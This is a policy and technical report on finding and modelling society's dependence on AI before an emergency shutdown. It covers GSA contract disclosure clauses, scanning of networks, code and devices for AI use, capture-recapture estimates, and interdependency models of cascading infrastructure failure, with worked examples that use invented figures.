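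If the invented water utility were a federal agency buying through GSA, the final clause would cover its chatbot. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the text now expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools. The clause would not cover the forecast or the alarm, because neither uses a language model. It would therefore reveal only one of the utility's three systems, the one it could most easily do without. GSA wrote the clause to protect government data, so it makes sense to cover a chatbot that reads staff letters.

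The remedies reflect the same purpose. Under the two drafts, a contractor had to pay for removing a system only if GSA ended the contract because the contractor had broken the rules on bias. There was no specific penalty for omitting a model from the list, though GSA could presumably have used its ordinary powers to end a contract. The final clause allows the government to suspend its use of a model whenever it likes. Suppliers must also help customers move their data to another service, but the published accounts of the clause mention no duty to keep a service running while its model is suspended.

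### How duties pass down the chain

GSA normally has a contract only with its direct supplier, the prime contractor. It reaches subcontractors through a flow-down, a term that requires the prime contractor to put the same duties into its subcontracts. If GSA bought PipeWatch through a reseller, the reseller would have to bind Harrow, and Harrow would have to bind Northlake. If Northlake were replacing Orion 3, it would then have to tell Harrow, Harrow would tell the reseller, and the reseller would tell GSA.

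The March draft made the prime contractor responsible for every company that supplied it with AI. In June GSA proposed separate terms for a model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider. A contractor could either pass these terms on or obtain a signed statement from each company that it complied. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, 2026) argues that neither option is practicable, because the large AI companies offer standard terms that customers can't negotiate and don't sign statements for individual contracts. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, noted that a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may have no contract with the company that uses it.

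GSA largely accepted this criticism. The final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data, a principle that an Nvidia executive had urged GSA to adopt over the summer. The change suits data protection but leaves gaps in a map of dependence. Northlake receives PipeWatch's flagged readings, so the duties could apply to it. If Harrow had licensed its local pressure model from another company, that company would never see the readings and would have no duties to GSA, even though PipeWatch could not flag anything without the model.

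The Coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading AI companies and publish a list of those it accepts. This may be the best idea in the consultation for an emergency planner. A few developers supply a large share of hosted models, and GSA could use its agreement with each to require disclosure of which vendors resell or build on its models for government work. Subcontractors would then not have to get this information from companies many times their size.

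### Broad and narrow definitions

A broad definition encourages suppliers to declare everything. Suppose a city asks all its contractors to list any AI they use. The firm that cleans its offices has a spam filter, a route planner and accounting software that flags odd invoices, and it can't be sure whether its other software uses AI. Its safest answer is a standard statement that its software may contain AI, which nearly every other contractor could truthfully sign too. The Coalition objected to the words "or made available" in the June draft on similar grounds, because a large company would have to list every LLM its staff could open, whether or not they used it for the government.

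Some invented numbers show the drawback of each approach. Say the city has 400 suppliers, and 12 of them provide something that would fail within a week and harm the public if its model stopped. If the city asks about AI in general, 360 suppliers answer yes, including all 12, and it must investigate 30 firms for every one that matters. If it asks only about language models that it is deliberately buying, 20 answer yes, which is few enough to review, but the list misses nine of the 12.

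Exceptions for embedded AI cause the same problem as a narrow definition. The Coalition pointed out that the June draft defined neither "common commercial product" nor "incidental", and that a product that calls a hosted model over a network might not count as having one "embedded" in it. It wanted GSA to exempt any commercial product that has an LLM embedded in it, integrated into it or used with it. BSA (2026), which represents software companies, also asked for a wider exception. The Coalition's wording would exempt PipeWatch and nearly everything else a waterworks might buy ready-made.

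A buyer could avoid both problems by defining AI broadly but asking only about AI whose loss would seriously affect the service. The clause might ask suppliers to name any software that predicts, classifies, detects unusual patterns or generates content, if the service would stop or become unsafe within 30 days of losing it. The words "become unsafe" cover the alarm, since water would still flow without it. Suppliers should answer as if no fallback existed, because they rarely know what a customer's staff could do by hand. The city's cleaning firm would have nothing to declare, while the utility's suppliers would have to name both the forecast and the alarm. Some suppliers would misjudge the consequences, but the customer could check a short list of specific claims more easily than 360 copies of the same sentence.

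### What suppliers object to

Suppliers' concern about trade secrets is strongest where a buyer wants to know how a model works. The June draft allowed the government to request information on a model's decision-making and testing. The Coalition replied that only the developer has this information, so contractors can't provide it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft contained an exception for trade secrets. Planning a shutdown requires only the model's name, its supplier and where it runs. Even these details can be sensitive for a small vendor whose product is mostly someone else's model, since customers might go straight to the developer. Such a vendor could give the model's name to a regulator in confidence.

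The name of a model could also help attackers, who might study the model for weaknesses before attempting a break-in. But one supplier's declaration to one customer reveals little, and the customer already has to protect much more sensitive documents. The danger is greater when somebody collects thousands of declarations in one place.

The cost of disclosure depends on what a supplier has to record. The Coalition feared that the June draft might require staff to log every use of a chatbot. PSC asked for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens. But the Coalition did not oppose listing the models that contractors use on a contract. It said such a list would be sufficient for GSA's aims and cited this as a reason to drop the logging. Since the Coalition's members make a large share of the sales under GSA contracts, this suggests that a short list of models is commercially acceptable.

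The hardest objection to answer is that models change often. The June draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model, but they often learn of a change only when the developer announces it. A contractor that relied on Copilot could not have given 30 days' notice of the OpenAI change in July 2026, because Microsoft gave its customers only 15. GSA kept the 30 days for changes in general, but when a developer retires a model, the contractor now has five business days from the developer's announcement to give notice. The clause also has separate rules for emergency changes. Five days is reasonable for routine updates, but it would have been of little use in June, when Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because of a government order.

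### Compliance so far

Most of these duties are too new to have a record of compliance. GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026 for new solicitations, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that officials may add it to older contracts. The clause is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's purchasing regulations that remains policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice. In the EU, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general models only in August 2026, and the high-risk duties are more than a year away.

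An older New York City law on automated hiring tools gives some idea of what to expect. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use these tools to publish a bias audit of them and to notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether it does. The investigators therefore couldn't tell whether an employer without an audit was breaking the law or had concluded that it didn't apply.

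GSA's self-deleting clause could produce the same uncertainty, because a contract without a declaration may involve no LLM or one that somebody judged incidental. Buyers can reduce the problem by requiring suppliers with nothing to declare to state "none", give a reason and sign. Few American contractors would knowingly sign a false answer, because they risk heavy penalties if they knowingly make false statements to get paid by the government. But a reseller that doesn't know its pump controller contains a model would still sign in good faith.

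## Finding AI by scanning networks, code and devices

Searching for traces of AI can find a model that neither the buyer nor the reseller knows about. Software that uses AI may open a network connection, load a model file or incur a charge, and many organisations already record these events. Most search tools were designed to catch staff using unapproved AI, because companies worry about leaked data. They work best on office computers, and much less well on a vendor's servers or inside a pump controller.

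### Network and domain-name logs

To call a hosted model, a program usually looks up the numerical address for the service's name, then opens an encrypted connection to that address. An organisation that logs these lookups and connections can compare them with a catalogue of known AI services to learn which computers called which service, and when. At the invented water utility, this comparison would quickly reveal the staff chatbot.

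The search can find only the services listed in its catalogue. For *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compiled a catalogue of 184 entries, including model developers, aggregators that resell many developers' models, and relays that pass requests on under another name. They note that a commercial Microsoft tool lists more than 31,000 applications but has the same limit. If a program uses an aggregator, the log contains only the aggregator's name, so a planner could not tell which developer's shutdown would affect the program.

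Somebody also has to keep the catalogue up to date. *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) describes using language models to do this, so that a university could block chatbots during exams. The models classified each website by whether it offered general-purpose chat, and excluded one that mentioned AI agents but had a different main purpose. That criterion suits exams, but it would also exclude a company that sells AI leak detection.

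Network logs normally identify the computer that made a call but not the program. They can miss laptops that staff use at home, and they miss models that run on the computer itself. The amount of traffic doesn't reveal AI use either. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) measured an average of 7,593 bytes for a prompt and its reply, which is comparable to email or web browsing.

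Patterns in encrypted traffic can help identify which language model is in use. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten language models and trained a classifier on the size, direction and timing of the data packets. The classifier identified the model with an average accuracy of 97.7%. In a separate test, adding instructions around the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. All the traffic came from models the researchers ran themselves, so the results don't show whether the method could distinguish AI traffic from a company's other traffic, such as backups and video calls.

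A government could also search from outside, without access to anyone's logs. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) measured publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for hosting one's own models. It sorted them by the domain name registered for each address, though some addresses had none. A search like this finds only servers that their owners have left exposed, so it would miss a waterworks that keeps its servers off the public internet.

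### Calls from a vendor's own servers

Whether a customer can see a product's calls to an AI model depends on where the product makes them from. PipeWatch, the invented leak detector, calls Northlake's hosted model from the utility's server, so a lookup for Northlake would appear in the utility's log.

The utility's existing alarm, by contrast, sends pressure readings to the monitoring firm's cloud service and receives alerts back. The firm's software passes the readings to the model, and that exchange takes place entirely between computers in the cloud. The utility's log would look the same if the firm employed people to read the numbers. Better equipment at the utility would not detect the model, because no traffic to or from it crosses the utility's network. The monitoring firm could search its own network, but the utility would then be relying on a supplier's answer again.

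### Gateways that record each call

A gateway is a server that an organisation places between its programs and the models they use. Each program sends its request to the gateway, which adds the access key, forwards the request and logs it. These logs are more useful than network logs because they name the model and can identify the program. In an interview with VentureBeat, Merritt Baer of Enkrypt AI recommended logging calls at points like this to build "a live map of usage". Her company sells AI security products, but the advice is sound for software that an organisation controls.

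A gateway records only the calls that pass through it. Canale and Soulis note that most AI agents and programming kits let users reroute calls by changing one setting. An organisation can prevent this by blocking direct connections to AI services, though the block will need its own catalogue of those services. The alarm's calls would bypass the utility's gateway.

### Code, model files and access keys

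Anyone with a program's source code can search it for AI libraries. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* searched public code for 363 patterns from 23 Python libraries that load models from Hugging Face. It then analysed each match to confirm that the file called a model and to extract the model's name. It found 28,065 projects that used the libraries correctly.

The researchers discarded projects if they could not determine the model's name from the code. This made sense for a study of licences, but a search for dependence should keep these projects and flag them for a person to check. A program may read the model's name from a settings file when it starts, so its code can show that it uses AI without showing which model. The study also covered only Python and libraries for one site's models, so similar searches for hosted models would need their own search patterns.

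Scanners can also search for access keys, the codes an AI company uses to identify which account to charge. A key in a settings file shows that somebody arranged access to a model, but not that the program still uses it. Scans can also miss keys, because a well-run organisation keeps them in a protected store where an ordinary scan won't find them.

Without source code, a scanner can search an installed product for model files. Many formats have a recognisable marker. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) located a model in an Android service by finding "TFL3", the marker for the TensorFlow Lite format, near the start of a file. This method fails if the developer has encrypted the file. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier study in which only 41% of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected. *NeuroDeX* also deals with models compiled into the program, which leaves no separate model file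 to find.

Breaking the encryption is difficult because, as *THEMIS* (2025) explains, developers can write their own decryption routines. A dependency record doesn't require extracting the model, though. The library that runs it may still be recognisable, which would be enough reason to ask the vendor. These studies mostly concern phone apps, which anyone can download, whereas the software in a pump controller is usually harder to obtain.

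### Monitoring programs on devices

Asset-management agents, which are unrelated to AI agents, are small programs that list the software on each computer. They find installed products easily but can miss a home-made AI agent, which may be a few dozen lines of code with no installer or product name.

Canale and Soulis tested four ways of finding such agents on a Windows laptop. They wrote 12 imitation AI agents, which contacted AI services or a local stand-in for one, and compared them with nine ordinary workloads. Three of the nine were copies of the agents that instead contacted services unrelated to AI. They ran each test five times, and the table shows the majority results.

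| Method | What it looks for | Agents found, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | Known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behaviour rule | A script runner with an encrypted connection that also runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behaviour rule | Any program that does the same | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | Known AI services, combined with behaviour and settings | 12 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three copies, because a copy differs from the agent only in the service it contacts. They also flagged a routine software installation. Agent Detector, Canale and Soulis's tool, avoided these mistakes by identifying the service.

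Canale and Soulis acknowledge that its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. They had corrected the tool after seeing earlier results on the same tests, and it found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. With so few agents, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%. Agent Detector also missed three agents in separate tests of its limits: one that used an unknown relay, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside a virtual machine.

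The timing also favoured the tool, because it scanned seconds after each agent started, whereas in normal use it would scan once an hour. Many AI services share addresses with unrelated websites, so the tool relies on Windows' temporary record of recent lookups to tell them apart. In a longer trial with four such services, it could no longer identify any of the connections after 295 seconds, although all stayed open. An alarm that keeps one connection open for weeks could therefore be harder to identify than a chatbot that someone opens twice a day. A scan takes only about 0.15 seconds, so running it every minute would help. Continuously logging each program's lookups would probably work better, but Canale and Soulis did not test this.

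Repeated scans are more likely than a single scan to find programs that connect intermittently. One imitation agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls, and the tool found it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. If the agent ran all day and each scan had the same chance of finding it, eight hourly scans would find it at least once about 98% of the time.

### Sign-in and spending records

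Many organisations have a central sign-in system that records which employees open which applications. They can also search their invoices, card statements and cloud bills for the names of AI companies. These records can reveal a subscription that staff use only at home, where the company's network logs would miss it. They also show which department pays, so a planner knows whom to ask.

They miss free tools, private accounts, AI that comes with a product at no extra charge, and any model that a vendor pays for. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 70% of those who regularly used AI at work used free public tools, and 42% used tools from their employer.

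### Industrial control networks

The most critical equipment is often the hardest to scan. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes operational technology as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment, such as the controllers that run pumps and valves. *Asset inventory in ICS environments*, by the security consultancy SEQRED, explains that these controllers cannot run asset-management agents. Some also communicate over serial cables, which ordinary network monitoring doesn't cover.

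Engineers prefer passive monitoring on these networks. A switch sends a copy of the traffic to a separate computer, which identifies devices from the messages they exchange. Active scanning queries each device directly, which may crash old controllers or trigger safety systems, according to course notes from LMU. The notes advise doing it only during maintenance. Blomgren (2019), in *Active Network Scanning in OT Environments*, argues that occasional active scans are still essential because devices give some information only when queried. Blomgren worked for Belden, which sells network equipment, but the point is plausible.

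Neither kind of scan is likely to find a small model inside a controller. Suppose a pump controller reads the pressure from a sensor wired to it, runs the model on its own chip and changes the pump's speed. It does this without contacting another computer. If it reports the new speed to the control room, the message looks the same as one from a controller that uses a simple formula.

Running a model does leave a trace in the chip's electricity use. Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, ran four small models on a cheap microcontroller and measured its power use. From five runs of a model, they could detect whether someone had altered it. Their method requires access to the chip and checks a model the tester already knows is there, so it would not help much in a search of a thousand pumping stations.

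Tenable advertises that its product "automatically discovers all devices" on an industrial network and produces a complete inventory. Even if it does, that inventory would not necessarily list the AI models inside the devices. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025) recommends combining a digital survey with a physical inspection and recording 14 priority details for each device. None of these details is about AI, but they include the manufacturer and model number, which identify whom to ask about AI and which product to ask about.

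### Estimating what two lists both missed

A single detection method can miss nearly all AI use. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covered more than 180 million software projects and found that counting only automated user accounts understated the use of Claude Code by a factor of 30. The study concerned build-time AI, but an organisation that scans in only one way has the same problem and may not realise it.

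Some vendors estimate how much AI goes unseen. Canale and Soulis cite one that studied its own customers and reported that their security teams saw about a third of the AI in use. The vendor presumably treated the AI its product detected as the total, although the product must miss some too.

Two incomplete lists can provide a better estimate. Biologists use the same calculation, known as capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose a hospital's staff survey finds 120 uses of AI, a scan finds 90, and 45 are on both lists. The survey found 45 of the scan's 90, or half. If it also found half of all the AI uses in the hospital, the total is:

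120 × 90 / 45 = 240

The two lists together contain 120 + 90 − 45 = 165 different uses, which leaves 75 of the estimated 240 unseen. Chance could move that estimate by about 40 in either direction.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a use no more or less likely to be on the other. This is rarely true, because both methods tend to find popular chatbots and miss obscure programs. This increases the overlap between the lists, which makes both methods look more thorough than they are and the estimate too low.

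The error can be large. Suppose the hospital really has 60 easy uses and 360 hard ones. The survey finds 48 of the easy ones and 72 of the hard ones. The scan finds 45 of each, and the lists share 36 easy uses and 9 hard ones. The totals are still 120, 90 and 45, so the formula still gives 240 instead of the true 420. Calculating each group separately gives the right answer in this example, with 60 easy uses (48 × 45 / 36) and 360 hard ones (72 × 45 / 9). In practice, an analyst could separate office tools from clinical equipment, though some differences would remain within each group.

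Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If staff call a program "the forecast" and the scan lists it under a file name, the analyst may count it as two uses. Missing nine of the 45 matches this way would raise the estimate from 240 to 300. False alarms in the scan also raise the estimate, because they add to the scan's total without adding matches.

The 240 is at best an estimate of the AI that a survey or a scan could have found. If the hospital also had 50 infusion pumps running AI models that no employee knew about and no scan could detect, all three numbers would stay the same, and so would the estimate. To find out about that AI, the hospital would have to ask the pumps' manufacturer.

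### From a detected model to a function

Suppose a scan of the utility's control room finds a model file on a server and a program that opens it every night at two. The scan shows where the AI runs and partly identifies it. The file doesn't show that the program schedules the pumps, what would happen without it, or how soon.

Software can guess to some extent what type of work an AI agent is doing from its network traffic. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the traffic of 3,114 agent runs and tested 13 methods of analysing it. The best method identified which of five broad kinds of task an agent was doing, such as answering questions or operating an application, with 72.7% accuracy. Even with perfect accuracy, a planner would not know whether the answers went to a trainee or to the engineer on duty.

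Activity is also a poor guide to importance. On the laptop that Canale and Soulis used, two background services belonging to AI products ran even when nobody used the products.

Somebody therefore has to talk to the people who run the service. CISA's guidance similarly says that owners of ordinary equipment need to understand a component's role in the physical process, and may have to go and look at it. The interviewer would ask who uses the model's output, then go through the removal test with them. At half an hour each, the hospital's 165 known uses would take about two working weeks. It would be sensible to start with anything that keeps running at night, when most of the chatbot's users have gone home.

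## Modelling AI as a sector on which other infrastructure depends

Interviews can show what a hospital would lose without its own AI, but not what it would lose if the power company's AI stopped. A hospital with no AI could lose electricity because the grid's operators could no longer balance supply and demand without theirs. For more than 20 years, researchers have modelled how damage spreads from one infrastructure system to another, mostly in storms, blackouts and attacks. A planner could add AI to these models as another system, if someone could estimate how strongly each of the others relies on it.

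### Four kinds of interdependency

Much of this research uses vocabulary from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). They cited the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite and California's long power crisis as evidence that trouble in one system affects others. They sorted the links between systems into four kinds, which the table applies to AI.

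| Kind | What links the systems | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | One needs the other's material output | A data centre needs electricity and cooling water |
| Cyber | One needs information that the other transmits | The water utility's alarm needs alerts from a model in the cloud |
| Geographic | One local event can affect both | A flood reaches a data centre and the substation beside it |
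| Logical | Anything else, usually a rule or a human decision | Login.gov's remote identity checks need AI because of a federal standard |

AI's dependencies on other infrastructure are mostly physical, while other infrastructure depends on AI mostly through cyber links. A small model inside a pump controller fits none of the four kinds of dependency (physical, cyber, geographic and logical), because they describe links between systems and this model is part of the utility's own equipment.

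Ouyang (2014), in *Review on modeling and simulation of interdependent critical infrastructure systems*, compared five such classifications with ten effects from real disasters, including the 2003 blackout in North America. Only the classification by Rinaldi and colleagues covered all ten, partly because its "logical" category includes whatever the other three leave out. Six of the ten effects fell into that category. In one case, most petrol stations could not pump fuel, and drivers looking for a working station caused traffic jams.

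Logical links are also the ones analysts most often ignore. *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016) says that analysts treated these links as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely included them in assessments. That omission would matter in an AI shutdown. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 because of a government order, not an equipment failure. The effects of a shutdown also depend on human decisions, such as whether a utility's manager sends out a night patrol when the alarm stops working.

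### The inoperability model

Haimes and Jiang published the best-known numerical model of these effects in 2001. They adapted it from the economist Wassily Leontief's account of how industries buy from one another. Sellevåg (2021), in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences*, a study for Norway's defence research institute, gives the basic equation:

q = A\*q + c\*

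Here q lists each sector's inoperability, the share of its normal output that it loses, from 0 (normal) to 1 (total loss). The q(t) in the earlier calculation of hours to harm instead measured what remained. The list c\* holds the direct losses from the event, before any knock-on effects. A\* is a table of coefficients, one for each pair of sectors. If the coefficient for communications' reliance on power is 0.4, communications loses 40% of its output when power stops entirely, and 4% when power loses 10% of its output.

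Each sector's loss therefore depends on the losses of the others, which depend on its own. Solving for all of them at once gives:

q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c\* = c\* + A\*c\* + A\*²c\* + …

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. The sum on the right breaks the solution into the direct losses, the losses they cause in other sectors, the losses those cause in turn, and so on in ever smaller amounts.

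### A worked example

The table uses invented coefficients for three sectors. Each entry shows how much the row's sector loses when the column's sector stops completely.

| | AI | Power | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Power | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Communications | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

A government switches off all AI, so AI's inoperability is 1. AI's own row contains only zeros because a system that is fully off has nothing more to lose. The other two rows give:

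power = 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × communications

communications = 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × power

Substituting the second equation into the first gives power = 0.14 + 0.08 × power, so power loses 0.14 / 0.92, or 0.152, of its output, and communications loses 0.261. Without the knock-on effects, power would lose 0.1 and communications 0.2. Most of the difference comes from the first round, in which each sector loses a further 0.04 because of the other's direct loss. The next round adds 0.008 to power's loss and 0.016 to communications'.

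Suppose that communications relies on AI much more than anyone had recorded, and the true coefficient is 0.5. Perhaps the phone companies reported their chatbots but overlooked the models that route calls.

| | Forecast from the records | With the true coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.152 | 0.217 |
| Communications | 0.261 | 0.587 |

The forecast for communications was less than half the true loss. If the government had decided that the public could manage without 40% of communications for a few days, it would have gone ahead because the forecast was only 0.261, and badly misjudged the result. Although the power companies' own records were perfect, their true loss was 43% higher than forecast because they rely on communications.

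No coefficient is negative, so a link missing from the table can only make the predicted losses too small. A government that relied on incomplete records would tend to think a shutdown safer than it was, unless another error raised the predicted losses.

### Time, thresholds and substitution

However, the model's fixed coefficients would lead it to overstate losses, because a company in the model that loses one AI supplier never switches to another or goes back to doing the work by hand. Real companies do both, but they are less able to when a shutdown affects many of them at once, because they will all turn to the same remaining suppliers and the same retired engineers.

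The basic equation also has no clock. It gives the losses once everything has settled, and a planner needs to know how soon they arrive. Haimes and colleagues later added a dynamic version, which moves each sector a fraction of the way towards its final loss at every step:

q(t+1) − q(t) = K[A\*q(t) + c\* − q(t)]

K sets how fast each sector's output changes. If both sectors in the example move at 0.1 per hour, power loses about 9% of its output in the first 12 hours and communications loses 16%. After 48 hours the losses are 15% and 25%, close to their final levels. The same equation describes recovery. In Sellevåg's example, a sector takes 30 days to go from a total loss to a loss of 5%, which corresponds to a speed of about 0.1 per day.

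In this version, losses grow fastest at the start and then level off. Losses at the invented water utility follow almost the opposite pattern. If it loses its demand forecast in a heatwave and its level switches fail, customers notice nothing for 48 hours while the reservoirs drain, and then the taps run dry. Many services have a similar reserve, such as the batteries in a mobile phone mast or the cash in a bank's machines. Sellevåg acknowledges that the exponential curve may not suit every case. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) partly addresses this by allowing each system several states of partial failure. Its case study joins a power grid to a water network.

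Because the model is linear, it also has no thresholds, and doubling the direct disruption always doubles the resulting inoperability. It can even produce impossible values. If communications relied on AI with a coefficient of 0.95, the equations above would give communications an inoperability of 1.08, although the maximum is 1. Modellers who use economic data often avoid such results by limiting the direct disruption to 0.1, since a large disruption may change how sectors depend on one another. A complete AI shutdown would be ten times that limit.

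### Where the coefficients come from

The model's results depend on the accuracy of A\*, and Sellevåg describes three ways to set its coefficients. Haimes and Jiang originally wanted to trace the physical connections between systems. If a failure of one system would certainly halve another's output, the coefficient is 0.5. If the outcome varies, the analyst has to work through all the scenarios and take an average. This takes enormous effort for all but the simplest systems, so few people have the data.

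Most later studies took the coefficients from national accounts, which record how much each industry buys from every other. *Modeling interdependencies of critical infrastructures after hurricane Sandy* (Cimellaro, Crupi and colleagues, 2019) shows how this works with American data. One table lists the goods and services each industry makes, and another lists those it uses. Dividing each column by its total and then multiplying the two tables gives each industry's purchases from the others as a share of its own production. A further adjustment scales the national figures to a region.

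These input-output tables have no row for AI. Santos (2006) based his coefficients on the North American Industry Classification System, which groups businesses by their main activity, so an AI company's sales are counted with those of software publishers or data processors. The tables count an AI model inside a pump controller as part of the price of machinery, and they don't record a model built by a bank's own staff as a purchase.

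Adding a row would not solve the problem, because spending on a service does not measure the harm that losing it could cause. A water utility with a revenue of $40 million might pay $60,000 a year for its leak and intrusion alarm. That is 0.15% of its revenue, but losing the alarm could let an intruder contaminate the water.

Another oddity of the usual formula is that its coefficient measures how much a supplying industry would suffer if it lost a customer industry, because it divides the supplier's sales to that customer by the supplier's total output. If power companies sold 5% of their electricity to AI data centres, the formula would count power as 5% "inoperable" when AI was switched off, although the grid would have 5% to spare. Treating a disruption as a fall in demand may suit an airline that loses its passengers after a terrorist attack, but not a waterworks that loses its forecasts.

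A sudden fall in demand can still damage a grid. According to *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), large data centres cluster in a few regions and could destabilise the regional power system if they all disconnected unexpectedly. An emergency shutdown could therefore cause blackouts even if no power company used AI. An annual table of purchases cannot show this danger, because it comes from the speed of the disconnection.

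### Asking the operators

The third method is to ask experts, and Sellevåg recommends it for national planning. Each operator estimates how badly its own service would suffer if another sector failed for a given time. Operators usually know this quite well, but find it hard to say how their own failure would affect their customers. Sellevåg suggests a separate table for each of seven durations, from under two hours to more than a week. This would partly make up for the model's lack of a time dimension, since the water utility could enter zero for losing its forecast for one day and a large number for losing it for three.

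Like any survey, this approach can miss dependencies that respondents don't know about. An engineer who didn't know that the alarm used an AI model would score the loss of AI as negligible.

The experts' scale runs from 0.005 for a negligible effect to 0.5 for a complete stop, which would be 1 in the original version of the model. On the experts' scale, 0.1 means that a sector can provide only some essential services in a region, but in the worked example, power's reliance on AI of 0.1 means a loss of 10% of output. Mixing coefficients from the two methods would give meaningless results.

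Sellevåg tried the method on 13 sectors, including electricity, health, finance and satellites, with partly fictitious coefficients for an outage of 6 to 12 hours. Each simulation directly disrupted one sector at a level of 0.5 for 12 hours. The sectors affected only indirectly were worst off 40 to 80 hours after the start. If AI behaved similarly, a government that switched it off for 12 hours and saw little damage in that time could not assume that the damage had peaked.

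Another result shows that such a table can mislead. During the outage itself, a disruption to finance did slightly more total damage than one to electricity, 0.959 against 0.953. Sellevåg found this surprising and took it as a sign of the importance of indirect effects, but the ranking is explained by the table's coefficients for how far a sector's loss feeds on itself, which are 0.05 for finance and 0.005 for electricity. Without the disrupted sector's own losses, the damage to all the others was 0.051 for electricity and 0.014 for finance. A planner choosing which sector's AI to protect first would need to check for this kind of effect.

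### Networks and simulations

Network models represent individual assets, such as substations and phone masts, and the links between them, instead of whole sectors. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010), a famous example, models two networks of equal size in which every node depends on one particular node in the other, as a substation might need a communications link to control it and the link might need the substation's electricity. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. When some nodes fail at random, their partners fail too, which cuts off more nodes, and failures spread back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail or none are left working.

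Such pairs can collapse abruptly. If the links within each network are random and each node has four on average, a single network keeps a connected core until about 75% of its nodes have failed. Two interdependent networks lose their connected cores once about 39% of the nodes in one of them have failed. Just before that point, nearly a third of each network still works, and a little more damage stops all of it. The inoperability model cannot produce such a jump. If infrastructure behaved like this, switching off a few AI models without trouble would be poor evidence that switching off a few more was safe.

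Real infrastructure is less fragile than these networks, because a substation with a broken link can often run on its last settings or under local control. More recent models are more practical. *Modeling and solving cascading failures across interdependent infrastructure systems* (2024) searches for the combination of assets whose failure would disrupt service most. If the assets included AI systems, the same method could identify the services that most need a fallback before anyone orders a shutdown.

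Flow models also represent how much one system supplies to another. *A linear input dependence model for interdependent networks* (2021) centres on systems in which part of one needs deliveries from another to function, as a subway needs electricity. An analyst could treat answers from hosted AI models as a delivery, with a limit on how many each developer can supply. If one developer's models stopped, the requests would go to its competitors until they reached their limits. This would capture the substitution that the inoperability model leaves out.

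Simulations can also include human decisions. Agent-based simulations give each operator its own rules, such as borrowing technicians from the next town when an alarm fails, and show what happens when a thousand utilities try this on the same day. Sellevåg notes that agent-based and flow models can be accurate but need large amounts of computing and data that are hard to get. For AI, the data would be a dependency record for every asset. Sector models are appealing mainly because they need much less data, with 9 coefficients for three sectors and 169 for 13.

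### How well the models match real disruptions

Researchers have applied the inoperability model to many real events without necessarily testing its predictions. For Hurricane Sandy, Cimellaro and colleagues took the initial loss from the share of customers without power around New York in October 2012. They assumed the recovery time and the loss remaining afterwards, using information from the city government and earlier studies. The resulting curve could hardly have differed from the actual recovery, because these assumptions built the recovery into it. They also compared the predicted influence of one sector on another with incidents during the storm, which gives the model some support but is a fairly loose test.

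The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test for related models. *Modeling simultaneous supply and demand shocks in input output networks* (2021) fed estimates of the pandemic's shocks to Germany, Italy and Spain into existing input-output models that limit both supply and demand. The models returned solutions that no real economy could have. Even in the best possible outcome, calculated with a new method, the network greatly amplified the original shocks. The models' failure matters for AI because a general AI shutdown would resemble the pandemic more than a hurricane, with direct losses in nearly every industry at once.

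Cimellaro and colleagues report that analysts often consider input-output models likely to overestimate a disaster's losses, and a more flexible type of economic model likely to underestimate them. Overestimation might partly make up for the links missing from an AI table, but nobody could say by how much.

Records of actual failures are the best data for checking a model. *Empirical Framework for Characterizing Infrastructure Failure Interdependencies* collected failure patterns from media reports and official documents on the 2003 blackout, the 1998 ice storm in Quebec and three hurricanes in Florida in 2004. A similar collection for outages of AI services would be easy to start, though so far those outages have been short.

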